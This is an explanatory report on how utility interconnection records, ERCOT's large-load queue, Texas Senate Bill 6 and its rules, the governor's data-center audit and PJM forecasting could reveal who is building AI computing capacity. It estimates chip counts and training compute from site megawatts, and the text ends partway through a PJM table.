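# What Grid Connection Records and Energy Surveys Reveal About Who Is Building AI Computing Capacity

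## How a data center gets its power, and what a megawatt says about computing

A data center is a building that houses computers, along with the cooling and electrical equipment that keeps them running. In an AI data center, accelerators do most of the computing. These are chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that do the arithmetic needed to train AI models and respond to users. One H100, a chip from the American company NVIDIA that AI developers bought in large numbers in 2023, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of such chips uses as much power as a small city (Scher et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

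Engineers describe these sites by their power, the rate at which they use electricity, measured in megawatts (MW). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. American data centers of every kind now use roughly 4.5% of the country's electricity, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026).

A developer that wants tens of megawatts has to apply to a utility, and the utility has to study the request. This process can take years and leaves records. Those records might expose a hidden compute buildout, meaning computing capacity whose existence, size or end user the public or the regulator concerned does not know. The end user is the organization that decides what the computers run, which may be different from the applicant, the landowner and the building's operator. The definition is deliberately broad, so a gigawatt campus that local newspapers have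 photographed still counts as hidden if nobody outside the deal knows whose models run there.

### Why look at electricity

An observer could also count chips, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, has tried to do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's figures to work out how much capacity could still be hidden. Epoch could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it had found the buildings for only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Sales data make it much easier to identify a chip's owner than its location. A power connection always has a location and a size, but it may be in the name of an obscure company.

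Satellite images can also reveal data centers. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones in the sample, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Big cooling plants are easy to see from above, while a 1 MW site uses the same sort of chiller as a hotel or supermarket. Four misses are weak evidence for a cutoff, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis. A more basic limitation is that satellites can't detect a site until there is something to photograph, whereas a developer usually has to request power well before the building is finished.

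Electricity use is an ambiguous sign of a data center. Data centers draw power steadily, day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges, continuous-process factories and cryptocurrency mines. The federal government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined estimated capacity of 10,275 MW and single sites of up to 500 MW. A grid connection can also be reused for a different purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminum smelters in case someone has secretly converted one into a data center. A smelter already has a grid connection, so its owner might never need to file a new request.

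### The organizations that hold the records

The utility owns the wires that reach the customer and, in most states, also sells the power. A grid operator runs a region's transmission grid and power market, as ERCOT does in most of Texas and PJM does in 13 states and Washington, DC. A state commission, such as the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), regulates the rates and terms that utilities offer within the state. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the federal energy statistics agency. Maksimov's *Information Is Power* traces it to the 1973 oil embargo, when the government discovered that it had no credible energy figures of its own.

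Of these, the utility matters most for a new data center. According to the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2026), which studies grid engineering, utilities historically managed every customer connection themselves, whatever its size. Regional and federal bodies became involved only recently, because single customers have grown large enough to disturb the whole system.

### One request, from first inquiry to first bill

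Suppose a developer wants 100 MW for a site on farmland outside a mid-sized town. The project would be a large load, meaning a single electricity customer above a size set by rule, commonly 50 or 75 MW. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lists thresholds of 1 MW at Portland General Electric in Oregon, 25 MW at the Sunflower cooperative in Kansas and 75 MW at ERCOT, and one in New York that also depends on the voltage of the line.

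The developer first asks a utility whether there is spare capacity near a particular substation and when it would be available. The utility holds the record of this inquiry, which may be no more than an email and a salesperson's notes. The developer may well be asking other utilities about the same project. Kahrl and Frick report that utilities have trouble identifying these duplicates, and that some, like Santee Cooper in South Carolina, now ask customers what other sites they are considering.

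The applicant then files a load interconnection request, the formal application to connect to the grid or draw more power from it. At CPS Energy, the utility in San Antonio, the applicant submits a technical specification form and pays fees for the analysis. The utility reviews the form before its engineers start work. The main number on any such application is peak demand, the most power the site will draw at once. The utility keeps the file, and others may get a copy depending on the size of the load and the voltage at which it connects.

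The utility then studies the request, usually in two parts. An impact study examines how the new load would affect the surrounding grid. A facilities study uses the results to produce an engineering plan, which RMI, an energy research nonprofit, describes as construction-level design with firmer costs and schedules. At this stage, the records may start to be split among several organizations. Even a 10 MW load in the Midwest may need one study from the distribution utility and another from a separate company that owns the transmission lines, which then has to coordinate its results with the regional grid operator. But Kahrl and Frick could find only three regional operators with their own large-load process (those of Texas, New York and the central plains), and they note that regional operators generally lack the customer information that their member utilities have.

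If the developer still wants to go ahead, it signs an interconnection agreement, which sets the technical requirements, who builds what, and who pays. RMI notes that the customer often has to post significant financial security at this point. A separate electric service agreement covers the supply of power itself. These contracts are the first documents in the sequence that require a large financial commitment, so forecasters give them more weight. For its 2025 forecast, the California Energy Commission proposed, in its middle case, to count 70% of the power in signed service agreements and 33% of the power in active applications. It gave inquiries no weight. Santee Cooper, a utility, had all of its own applications but still had to estimate what would get built. It took 24 potential customers of between 2 and 500 MW, simulated 50,000 combinations of which would arrive and when, and planned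 for the median.

A grid connection can take years to build. American Transmission Company, which owns lines in the upper Midwest, expects planning and study to take 6 to 18 months, followed by 18 to 60 months of work if a line must be extended. National Grid's guide for large customers in New York allows more than two years for engineering, procurement and construction. During this time, the utility prepares designs, orders equipment and obtains easements, and the developer needs to get building permits from local government.

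Finally, the utility energizes the site, meaning it switches on the supply. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) explains why a customer may be unable to energize its full load on the date it requested. The utility again holds the records, and its meter readings and bills are the first outside the company to show power used rather than power requested.

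An interconnection queue is the list of requests that a utility or grid operator is studying. Most utilities and transmission companies don't publish their queues for loads, but ERCOT publishes monthly statistics on the status of its queue.

### Power plants stand in a different line

A company that wants to connect a wind farm or a gas plant to the grid also files a request and waits for studies, but those requests have long been listed in public interconnection queues, under standard procedures that FERC wrote for large generators. Kahrl and Frick write that, as of June 2026, FERC had declined to create equivalent procedures for loads. So a researcher can download a list of proposed power plants for much of the country, but not a list of proposed data centers.

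A data center that brings its own power can involve both the load queue and the generator queue. Behind-the-meter generation is power made on the customer's side of the utility meter, so the meter does not record it as a purchase. Co-location puts a large load at a power plant that supplies it directly. An off-grid site has its own supply and no connection to the public grid. If the customer connects to the grid, one project can produce separate files at two organizations. Kahrl and Frick give the example of a 20 MW load with 10 MW of solar panels and batteries. The transmission utility may study the load while the regional operator studies the panels and batteries. An observer who searches the generator queue might then find the panels but no information about the computers.

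### From megawatts to chips and operations

Suppose the observer does get hold of a number, say 75 MW. Two lines of arithmetic turn it into computing:

accelerators = site power / (overhead ratio × power per accelerator)

operations per day = accelerators × peak rate × utilization × 86,400

The overhead ratio, which the industry calls power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. It accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Power per accelerator includes the chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking around it. The peak rate is the number of arithmetic operations per second that the manufacturer advertises, and utilization is the fraction of that peak that a real training run achieves. The factor of 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

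For 2023-generation chips, reasonable values are an overhead ratio of 1.2, 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilization. Each chip takes 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68 kilowatts of site power, so 75 MW supports about 45,000 chips. Each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. The whole site performs about 1.5 × 10^24 a day, so it reaches 10^26 operations in about 65 days.

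The total of 10^26 operations is a useful reference point because proposed limits on AI tend to fall near it. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate four international proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

The 65-day estimate depends on the overhead ratio and the power per chip, and both are uncertain. Maksimov reports that computing equipment accounts for 60 to 95 percent of a data center's demand, which corresponds to overhead ratios from about 1.67 down to 1.05 and run times from 90 days down to 57. For power per chip, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work from NVIDIA's server specifications and put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each, which is close to the value above. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 10 MW for 10,000 chips,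 or 1 kilowatt each. If 1 kilowatt covered everything, including overhead, 75 MW would support 75,000 chips and the run would take 39 days. The method is accurate to within about a factor of two, which is enough to distinguish a frontier project from a university cluster.

Newer chips change the answer by more than that. NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips, its accelerator for 2026, or 2.5 kilowatts of site power per chip. The site's peak is 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training in 2023, or 4 × 10^15 per chip. With 8-bit numbers, which are coarser and faster to process, the peak is 7 × 10^20, or 17.5 × 10^15 per chip. NVIDIA's specifications for a single rack of 72 chips give the same 8-bit rate per chip.

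The table shows both generations of chip at the three sizes that matter most in American rules: 75 MW, the threshold for a large load in Texas; 50 MW, the other common cutoff; and 1 MW, where a federal survey of data centers starts. Utilization stays at 40% throughout.

| Site power | 2023-era chips | Time to 10^26 | Rubin chips (2026) | Time to 10^26, 16-bit | Time to 10^26, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
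| 75 MW | 45,000 | 65 days | 30,000 | 24 days | 5.5 days |
| 50 MW | 30,000 | 97 days | 20,000 | 36 days | 8 days |
| 1 MW | 600 | 13 years | 400 | 5 years | 14 months |

The times in the Rubin columns are based on the assumption that NVIDIA's 100 MW covers the entire site. If it covers only the computers, an overhead ratio of 1.2 makes those times 20% longer. The 8-bit column is a best case because the whole run would have to use the coarser format at the same utilization.

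A megawatt in 2026 powers about 2.7 times as much 16-bit training as it did in 2023, and up to 12 times as much training if the developer also switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year over the long run, or about fourfold over three years, which falls between those two figures. The amount of computing that fits under a fixed 75 MW threshold therefore grows every year.

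Strong models have turned out to need less computing than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, that some of them had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post from the next day, quotes Kaplan as adding that many of the models used considerably less, and cites a clarification that the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training.

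The same formula can estimate the power a training run needs. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 54 MW with 2023-era chips, which would put the site just over a 50 MW threshold. With Rubin chips, the same run needs about 20 MW in 16-bit arithmetic, or less than 5 MW in 8-bit arithmetic, which is below the size at which the satellite classifier worked reliably. On these numbers, a developer with Rubin chips could carry out a training run as large as those behind most of this year's Claude models at a site that neither a 50 MW nor a 75 MW rule would cover.

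This argument has limits. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks it allows for the largest ones to have used more. Nesov tentatively guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, used 3 × 10^26 operations, which would take about 60 MW of Rubin chips running for 90 days at 16 bits. (Nesov also thinks that training methods have since improved about threefold, so a model of that strength would now take 10^26.) The totals also cover only the training of finished models. Developers use more computing for experiments and abandoned runs, and a company that has to discover its own methods will need a bigger site than one that copies them. A 75 MW threshold still catches organizations that want to do frontier research at scale or serve a large public, but it no longer reliably catches a single training run.

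### What the number leaves out

These calculations all start from a figure for site power, and observers are most likely to get that figure from the developer's request. The requested figure is a ceiling, because developers ask for the peak they may eventually want, and according to Kahrl and Frick, data centers can take years to reach it. A 300 MW request might come from a site whose running machines use 60 MW, or from a project that has since moved to another state.

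National totals do not help much with this, because nobody compiles them from meter readings. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) provides the Berkeley Lab estimates that policymakers rely on, which model electricity use from planned shipments of computing equipment. It forecasts 649 terawatt-hours for 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. The width of that range equals about 37 GW of continuous demand, or close to 500 sites of 75 MW, so the total could not show that a particular site was missing from it.

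A megawatt figure also doesn't distinguish AI from other computing. The same 75 MW could power accelerators, a cryptocurrency mine, or a conventional cloud facility that hosts banking and email. Company disclosures rarely make clear which it is. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen major AI data center operators, which found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported data centers separately from the rest of the business.

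Even at a site full of accelerators, the power figure does not show whether the machines are training a new model or serving an existing one. Actual consumption gives some indication, because training makes demand jump or fall in under a second as the machines alternate between computing and saving their progress, while demand from serving users is steadier and rises and falls with the hours when people are awake. A utility with fast enough instruments could probably make an informed guess about a site that did mainly one or the other, but not from peak demand alone. A mixed site would be harder to judge. Anthropic's position is that this information has to come from inside the companies. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making three measures public, including how a developer allocates its computing.

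## Texas: the 2025 large-load law and ERCOT's queue

In June 2026, ERCOT was tracking requests from large loads for about 474 GW of power, roughly 90% of it for data centers, according to *ERCOT Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to a state senate committee (Vegas, 2026). The total is more than five times ERCOT's record peak demand. Senate Bill 6, a Texas law written with large loads in mind, passed both houses in May 2025 and took effect that summer.

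The law deals with costs and reliability. Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* explains that it is meant to keep ordinary customers from paying for lines that a utility built for a data center that never arrived. It does this by making applicants pay fees, prove that they are serious and disclose a few facts. The act does not contain the words "data center" and does not require customers to say what they will use the electricity for.

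### What the act requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, in the version both houses passed, instructs the PUCT to write standards for customers in ERCOT's region whose new or expanded connection would bring the load at a single site above 75 MW. The PUCT may not raise this threshold, and may lower it only if necessary to support business, limit wasted spending on the grid or keep the system reliable. It would struggle to justify a lower threshold as a way to find out who is training AI models, because that is not one of the listed purposes. The standards don't cover El Paso or the parts of the Panhandle and East Texas that are outside ERCOT's region.

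An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the utility's first study of the transmission grid, and a further fee if it later asks for more capacity. It must show that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or another legal interest. It must also make a financial commitment, which can be security set at a dollar amount per megawatt, a contribution to construction costs, or an agreement to pay for major equipment in advance. The utility refunds the security as the customer reaches its milestones, or if the customer withdraws, after deducting anything the utility is owed.

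These requirements discourage people from filing requests for land they don't control. They do little to identify a well-funded developer, for whom $100,000 is a trivial amount. Proof of site control names whoever holds the land, which can be a little-known subsidiary.

Two other provisions directly require customers to disclose information. Under one, a customer must tell its utility whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas that, if approved, would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The customer may withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details, so the utility may learn that a second request exists but not where it is.

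The legislature narrowed this duty before passing the bill. King's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), as the Senate passed it in March, covered similar requests "inside or outside this state". The enrolled text covers only requests in Texas. A developer that is also considering sites in Ohio and Virginia for the same project therefore has no duty under the act to disclose those sites. The earlier wording would have given Texas officials a way to connect their queue with those of other states, which would have been useful for counting real projects nationally.

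The second disclosure concerns backup generation. A connected customer must report on-site generators that cannot export power to the grid and that together can serve at least half of the site's demand. The utility must pass this information to ERCOT. Customers have no reason to enter such generators in the generator queue, so this report may be the only grid record of them. But the clause does not require customers to report generators that together cover less than half of the site's demand.

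ERCOT needs to know about backup generators because of the act's rules on curtailment (ordered cuts in demand). In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy in the market, it may have the utility order these customers either to run their generators or to reduce their load. Utilities must also prepare a way to cut off customers on transmission-voltage lines when ERCOT orders blackouts because the grid is short of power. That requirement covers loads connected after 2025, except for critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. The act also creates a service that pays customers with loads of 75 MW or more to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. Customers that already cut back when wholesale prices rise can't take part.

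From all of this, the state can learn how far a site can reduce its demand and how it would keep running, but not whose computers are inside. The act's disclosures are passed on as follows.

| Information | Who receives it first | Who else may see it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar requests in Texas | The utility | PUCT and ERCOT | No |
| Backup generation for at least half of demand | The utility | ERCOT | The act provides for no publication |
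| Site control and financial commitment | The utility | ERCOT, on request | The act provides for no publication |
| Plan to share a connection with an existing power plant | ERCOT, from the plant's side | PUCT | The PUCT posts its decision, without confidential details |

### Who may read the file

Subsection (k) of the act's main provision lets ERCOT obtain any information that a utility has collected from a large-load customer, to check compliance with the standards for transmission planning. It also makes "customer-specific or competitively sensitive information" obtained in this way confidential, and exempts it from the Texas Public Information Act (Chapter 552 of the Government Code), which lets journalists and researchers request government records.

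Because the clause says "or", customer-specific information is confidential even if it has no value to a competitor, and an applicant's name is plainly customer-specific. The clause also has no expiry date or public-interest exception, so the name remains just as protected after the building opens. The same sentence was in the bill that the Senate passed in March 2025, and the House's amendments did not change it.

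The clause protects what ERCOT obtains under the subsection but doesn't cover the utility's own copy. The Public Information Act applies to public bodies, so a researcher could use it to request that copy from a city-owned utility such as CPS Energy, but not from a private utility. The request might well fail, since the records law has a separate exemption for the competitive affairs of public power utilities. The large-load law also orders the PUCT to forbid utilities, public or private, from sharing the answer about similar requests with anyone except the PUCT and ERCOT, so a researcher could not get that answer through a records request to a utility.

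ERCOT can still see these projects, and it already collects more on its own forms than the act requires. The data survey that ERCOT (2025) uses for engineering simulations covers a contact's name and address, the load's GPS coordinates, and the type of load, chosen from a menu. It also has a line for a fuller description, including new technologies and large equipment. The contact could be a consultant who has never met the end user, but the coordinates are hard to falsify because engineers have to run a power line to the site. A list of coordinates and load types would greatly help to locate the chips in Texas that Epoch AI could not match to a building.

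ERCOT still had gaps in its information about large loads. In February 2026, RTO Insider's *ERCOT Wants Better Information, Clarity from Large Loads* (2026) reported that ERCOT had told the PUCT it was prioritizing a project to gather information from the more than 200 GW of large loads then in its queue. Van Winkle (2025), a PUCT attorney, had already written in *Texas Senate Bill 6* that part of the difficulty was that large customers were not used to dealing directly with regulators, and that officials might be talking to a site's owner or operator when the end-use customer was a tenant.

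### The interconnection rule

The act left the details to the PUCT, whose main rule is section 25.194 of title 16 of the Texas Administrative Code. The PUCT voted on March 12, 2026 to publish a draft that would apply to new loads of 75 MW or more, according to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. It adopted the rule on September 18 after softening some of the draft's tougher terms, as DiGangi reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). It dropped a nonrefundable interconnection fee and gave customers more time to meet the milestones for switching on.

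Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) reports that the abandoned fee was $50,000 per megawatt, or $3.75 million for a 75 MW site and $50 million for a 1 GW campus. Under the adopted rule, a customer pays a flat $100,000 to begin a study and can fall as much as 24 months behind its schedule before the utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT. The utility then deducts any unpaid bills from the customer's security and returns the rest.

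These changes make the queue harder to interpret. A nonrefundable fee would have driven out some requests for sites that nobody firmly intended to build. A project can also now miss its date by almost two years before the utility must formally flag its megawatts as unused. Until then, an idle reservation can look much like slow construction. The PUCT could not drop the disclosures, because the act requires them.

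### Data centers beside existing power plants

A co-located data center may share a meter with its power plant, so that the meter records only the net flow to or from the grid. Under Texas law, this is a net metering arrangement. The act requires a review before an existing plant makes such an arrangement with a new large load, because power the plant used to supply to the grid might now go to a single customer. The PUCT's rule for these reviews is section 25.205, and the adoption order published by the Texas Secretary of State sets out the procedure.

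The plant's representative first notifies ERCOT. Once ERCOT has all the information it requires, it has 120 days to study how sending the plant's output to the data center would affect the grid. It sends the results to the PUCT, which has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions. If the PUCT misses its deadline, the arrangement counts as approved.

This is the only part of the act that requires anyone to publish information about a particular project. For each notice, the PUCT must post its decision on its website, leaving out any competitively sensitive or confidential details. Outsiders can't join the case to learn more, because the act limits the parties to the PUCT, ERCOT, the local utility and the participants in the arrangement. Neighbors and journalists therefore have no right to demand documents or question witnesses.

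The PUCT has started to issue these decisions. In July 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) described a final order that lets an AI data center draw power from a neighboring wind farm. The data center must cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies, and the order limits its participation in programs that pay customers to use less power. According to Compute Law Blog, the first project approved under the rule was Crusoe's Goodnight campus, in April 2026. Crusoe develops data centers for other companies to use, so the public can learn the developer's name and the plant's location from such a case without learning whose models will run there.

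Van Winkle's slides mention that ERCOT has also published a list of the stand-alone plants that were operating on September 1, 2025. An observer could monitor the plants on this list, since a new data center beside one of them should eventually lead to a decision on the PUCT's website.

The watchlist is incomplete because the review does not apply if the plant's original registration included a co-located large load, or if the customer's parent company already owned most of the plant on January 1, 2025. More importantly, the review does not cover new plants. Vegas told the senators that a generator coming online now with a co-located load would not face the same outcome. A developer who builds a gas plant and a data center side by side therefore avoids the one Texas procedure that ends in a public decision about a named project. If the site also has no connection to the grid, it generally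 avoids ERCOT's process altogether.

### Batch Zero and the question about the end user

ERCOT used to study large loads one at a time. As requests increased, each new project changed the assumptions behind studies of nearby projects, and engineers had to redo work. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers* (2026) announced a replacement on June 18, 2026. ERCOT will now study projects of 75 MW or more in batches. The first is a transitional group called Batch Zero, and applications for the next should open in the summer of 2027, according to Utility Dive. At the end of a batch study, each developer learns how many megawatts the grid can supply to its project in each year from 2028 to 2032.

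To enter Batch Zero, a developer needed a qualifying study from the old process and had to submit a dynamic model, a simulation file that describes how the load will behave when grid voltage or frequency changes. By July 28, ERCOT had provisionally sorted 688 projects and judged 326 of them, totaling about 205 GW, eligible. Another 315 projects, totaling 274 GW, had no qualifying study, and 47 more, totaling 20 GW, had a study but never sent a model. More than half of the megawatts in the queue belonged to projects without a qualifying study, which is a good reason not to read 474 GW as a forecast.

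By August 20, ERCOT (2026) had reviewed 290 of the submitted models and found about 18% of them acceptable on the first attempt.

Batch Zero also includes the most direct question about end users in the Texas records. Depending on how a project qualifies, its developer may have to attest that it has ordered equipment with long delivery times and signed a construction contract, and that it has the necessary permits and an end-use customer. The attestation is a legal declaration, and the developer does not have to attach proof, but ERCOT can ask for it later. A developer that will use the power itself could then show its retail electricity contract, and any other developer could show a binding contract with the end-use customer.

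That contract would name a company with a real commitment to the site, which makes it far more useful to an investigator than the name on the application. But in the electricity industry, the "end-use customer" is the company that takes power at the site, which may not be the one using the chips. For example, a land company might file the request, a data center operator lease the finished building, a cloud provider install the chips, and an AI developer rent them by the month. The binding contract might then name the operator or the cloud provider, and the AI developer might not appear anywhere in ERCOT's file.

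Compute Law Blog notes that in the parts of Texas with retail competition, a data center buys its electricity from a retail provider, while the utility only delivers it. Establishing who is paying may therefore require both the utility's file and the retailer's contract.

ERCOT planned to check the attestations of only a sample of developers. After the governor intervened in August, the plan covered every developer in the batch whose project had not yet switched on.

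### The governor's audit

In a letter on August 3, Texas Governor Abbott told the heads of the PUCT and ERCOT to verify every data center in the interconnection process before letting any more move forward (Abbott 2026). The letter also requires them to collect information from each project on tax breaks and other public money, expected electricity and water use, on-site generation, cooling technology, effects on neighbors, and "ownership and controlling interests in the project".

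This goes further than Senate Bill 6, which requires no ownership information beyond the legal interest in the land. But Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) points out that the letter doesn't specify how detailed the ownership information has to be. A developer might name only its immediate parent company, or trace ownership to the people or funds at the top. Even a complete answer would cover only the project's owners, and the company that matters most for AI may be a tenant with no ownership stake.

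ERCOT divided the work in two. The first part checks whether projects meet the entry requirements for Batch Zero, through document requests and some site visits. ERCOT will disqualify any large load that fails or doesn't respond. The second part, the Community Impact Review, gathers the governor's wider list of information. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026) and released the questions on September 18 (Weber, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, 2026).

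The review's low size limit is its most useful feature for finding hidden computing. It covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines that have requested 25 MW or more, and ERCOT calls those between 25 and 75 MW medium loads. In April 2026, ERCOT knew of 157 medium loads totaling 8,766 MW, an average of about 56 MW each. By the arithmetic used earlier, an average medium load could power about 22,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in a little over a month with 16-bit numbers. Some of the 157 are cryptocurrency mines, and some will never be built, but sites of this size could support a frontier training run, and the 75 MW standards do not apply to them.

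ERCOT has less leverage over these smaller projects. It stopped approving energization for data centers and mines of 75 MW or more, which held up 17 sites that had completed every other step and expect to reach a combined 6,608 MW within five years. Medium loads aren't in Batch Zero, so ERCOT can't disqualify them from it, and their local utilities are connecting them as before. The governor's letter says any project that fails to comply must be denied, but ERCOT's published plan sets no specific penalty for medium loads that don't respond to the survey.

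Abbott justified the audit by saying that some data centers had failed to comply with an earlier PUCT survey of their water and power use, which the state budget law required. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that most operators had ignored the survey.

ERCOT plans to file both reports on December 10, 2026, a week before the PUCT discusses them. The public version should summarize developers' answers, but ERCOT intends to identify the loads that did not respond only in a confidential version. Public readers therefore won't learn which developers refused to answer, which would be one of the more interesting facts about a project. The review also excludes all data centers that are already running, because ERCOT sends its questions only to sites that have not yet energized.

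### What ERCOT publishes

The public record of ERCOT's load queue is a series of slide decks. lli-radar's website *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* compiles the totals from 30 of them, starting with 38 GW in September 2022. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* gives 63 GW for the end of 2024 and 226 GW for November 2025. Most of the growth since then has come from data centers.

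| Date | Requests tracked | Data center share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 38 GW | not given | lli-radar |
| End of 2024 | 63 GW | not given | Latitude Media |
| October 2025 | 189 GW | 69% | Van Winkle |
| November 2025 | 226 GW | about 77% | Latitude Media |
| May 2026 | 439 GW | about 87% | lli-radar |
| June 2026 | 474 GW | about 90% | Vegas |

Counts for the same period differ slightly depending on when ERCOT took the snapshot and how it classified projects. The *Large Load Update* from Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the region, put the queue above 200 GW in October 2025, with 80 projects of more than 1 GW each. The queue was 226 GW in November. *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025) attributes 72.9% of that to data centers, 8.8% to cryptocurrency mines and 1.2% to projects that combine the two. Part of the jump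 in 2026 came from a rush of submissions. In March, ERCOT was still processing 137 new ones for about 140 GW, an average of just over 1 GW each.

ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), the deck for that month, shows what a reader can learn beyond the total. It sorts the megawatts into five stages:

- projects that have not submitted studies, or whose requested megawatts ERCOT did not approve;
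- projects whose studies ERCOT is reviewing;
- projects with approved studies;
- projects with approval to energize that are not yet operating;
- projects that ERCOT has observed drawing power.

Other charts divide the queue by size, project type, transmission company, region, submission date and planned service date. The deck does not name projects or customers. ERCOT groups transmission companies with fewer than five customers in the queue under "Other", which it says it does to protect customer data.

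If one transmission company's total in these charts rises by several gigawatts between two slide decks, a very large request has probably arrived in its territory, and a reporter can start looking at land sales there. But this only narrows the search, and merging small groups hides the cases in which a single project would stand out most.

At the end of June 2026, ERCOT also had 1,949 active requests from generators, totaling about 463 GW, and its monthly reports list those projects individually. The load queue was almost exactly the same size, but only its totals are public. People often learn who is behind a Texas data center because the company chooses to disclose it. Microsoft, for example, announced a 2 GW data center in Pecos the same week the PUCT approved Batch Zero, Utility Dive reported.

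According to the March deck, ERCOT had given approval to energize to loads totaling 9,042 MW. It added together each site's highest demand in a month and got 3,883 MW. (The slides date this measurement to March 2025, which may be a misprint for 2026.) The sites were therefore using about 43% of their approved power, and less than 1% of the 474 GW that developers had requested by June.

ERCOT also calculated the sites' highest combined demand at any one moment, which was 3,801 MW. This is 98% of the first figure, so nearly all the sites must have been close to their own maximum at the same time. Steady computing and cryptocurrency mining would both produce that pattern.

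The first calculation requires separate measurements for each site, so ERCOT must know where each approved large load in Texas is and how much power it draws each month. ERCOT publishes only the sum of these readings. For a regulator trying to find computing capacity in use, the individual readings would be more useful than the whole queue of requests.

### The register of cryptocurrency miners

In 2023, two years before the large-load law, Texas passed Senate Bill 1929, which requires operators of cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW in ERCOT's region to register with the PUCT. Under a rule adopted in November 2024, the PUCT asks them for each facility's location, ownership and electricity demand.

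Unlike Senate Bill 6, the register applies to a particular use of computers, so each operator has to declare what its site does. Operators also report directly to a state agency, the PUCT, rather than through a utility. This makes it easier for outsiders to request the information, because the PUCT is subject to the Public Information Act. But a miner can argue that the information is a commercial secret, and the state's attorney general then decides whether the PUCT has to release it.

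A register of AI data centers like the one Texas keeps for cryptocurrency mines would be more useful to an investigator than anything in Senate Bill 6, although it would need to ask about tenants as well as owners. For now, a mine can switch to AI without being covered by any of the Texas rules. The mining register covers only mining. Senate Bill 6's interconnection standards apply only to new or expanded connections, so a buyer who stays within the site's existing capacity has nothing to file under them, and the governor's audit excludes sites that are already running. The largest mines in the federal government's national count draw up to 500 MW, which would power about 200,000 Rubin chips if the owner installed suitable cooling. Miners often shut down when electricity prices spike, while a company in the middle of a training run has good reason not to. The local utility might therefore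 notice the change, but these rules don't require it to tell anyone.

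## PJM: utility forecasts and a registry of large customers

PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, has no equivalent of ERCOT's list of data center requests. It has no load interconnection queue and relies on utilities to report large new customers, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). A developer in Ohio or Virginia applies to the local utility, and PJM learns about the project when the utility asks to have the project's demand added to PJM's long-term forecast.

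PJM publishes this forecast every January and uses it to decide how much generation to buy in its capacity auctions, which pay power plants in advance to be available in a later year. A forecast that is too high therefore costs electricity customers money. In July 2026, PJM expected data centers and other large loads to add 70 GW of demand by 2038, as Aton (2026) reported in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*.

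### How a project gets into the forecast

PJM describes the procedure in Manual 19, its forecasting rulebook, which it revised in June 2026. Each July, PJM asks its utilities to report changes in demand of 50 MW or more that PJM may not know about (PJM, 2026). Utilities had to send their requests for the 2027 forecast by September 4, according to a PJM timeline (PJM, 2026). Twelve utilities, including Dominion, AEP, PPL and FirstEnergy, presented their requests to a PJM subcommittee on September 29.

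The utilities fill in a standard template. Mooney (2026), a PJM planner, listed its contents in *Updated Large Load Adjustment Request Template*. The main items are:

| Subject | Existing customers | Planned customers |
|---|---|---|
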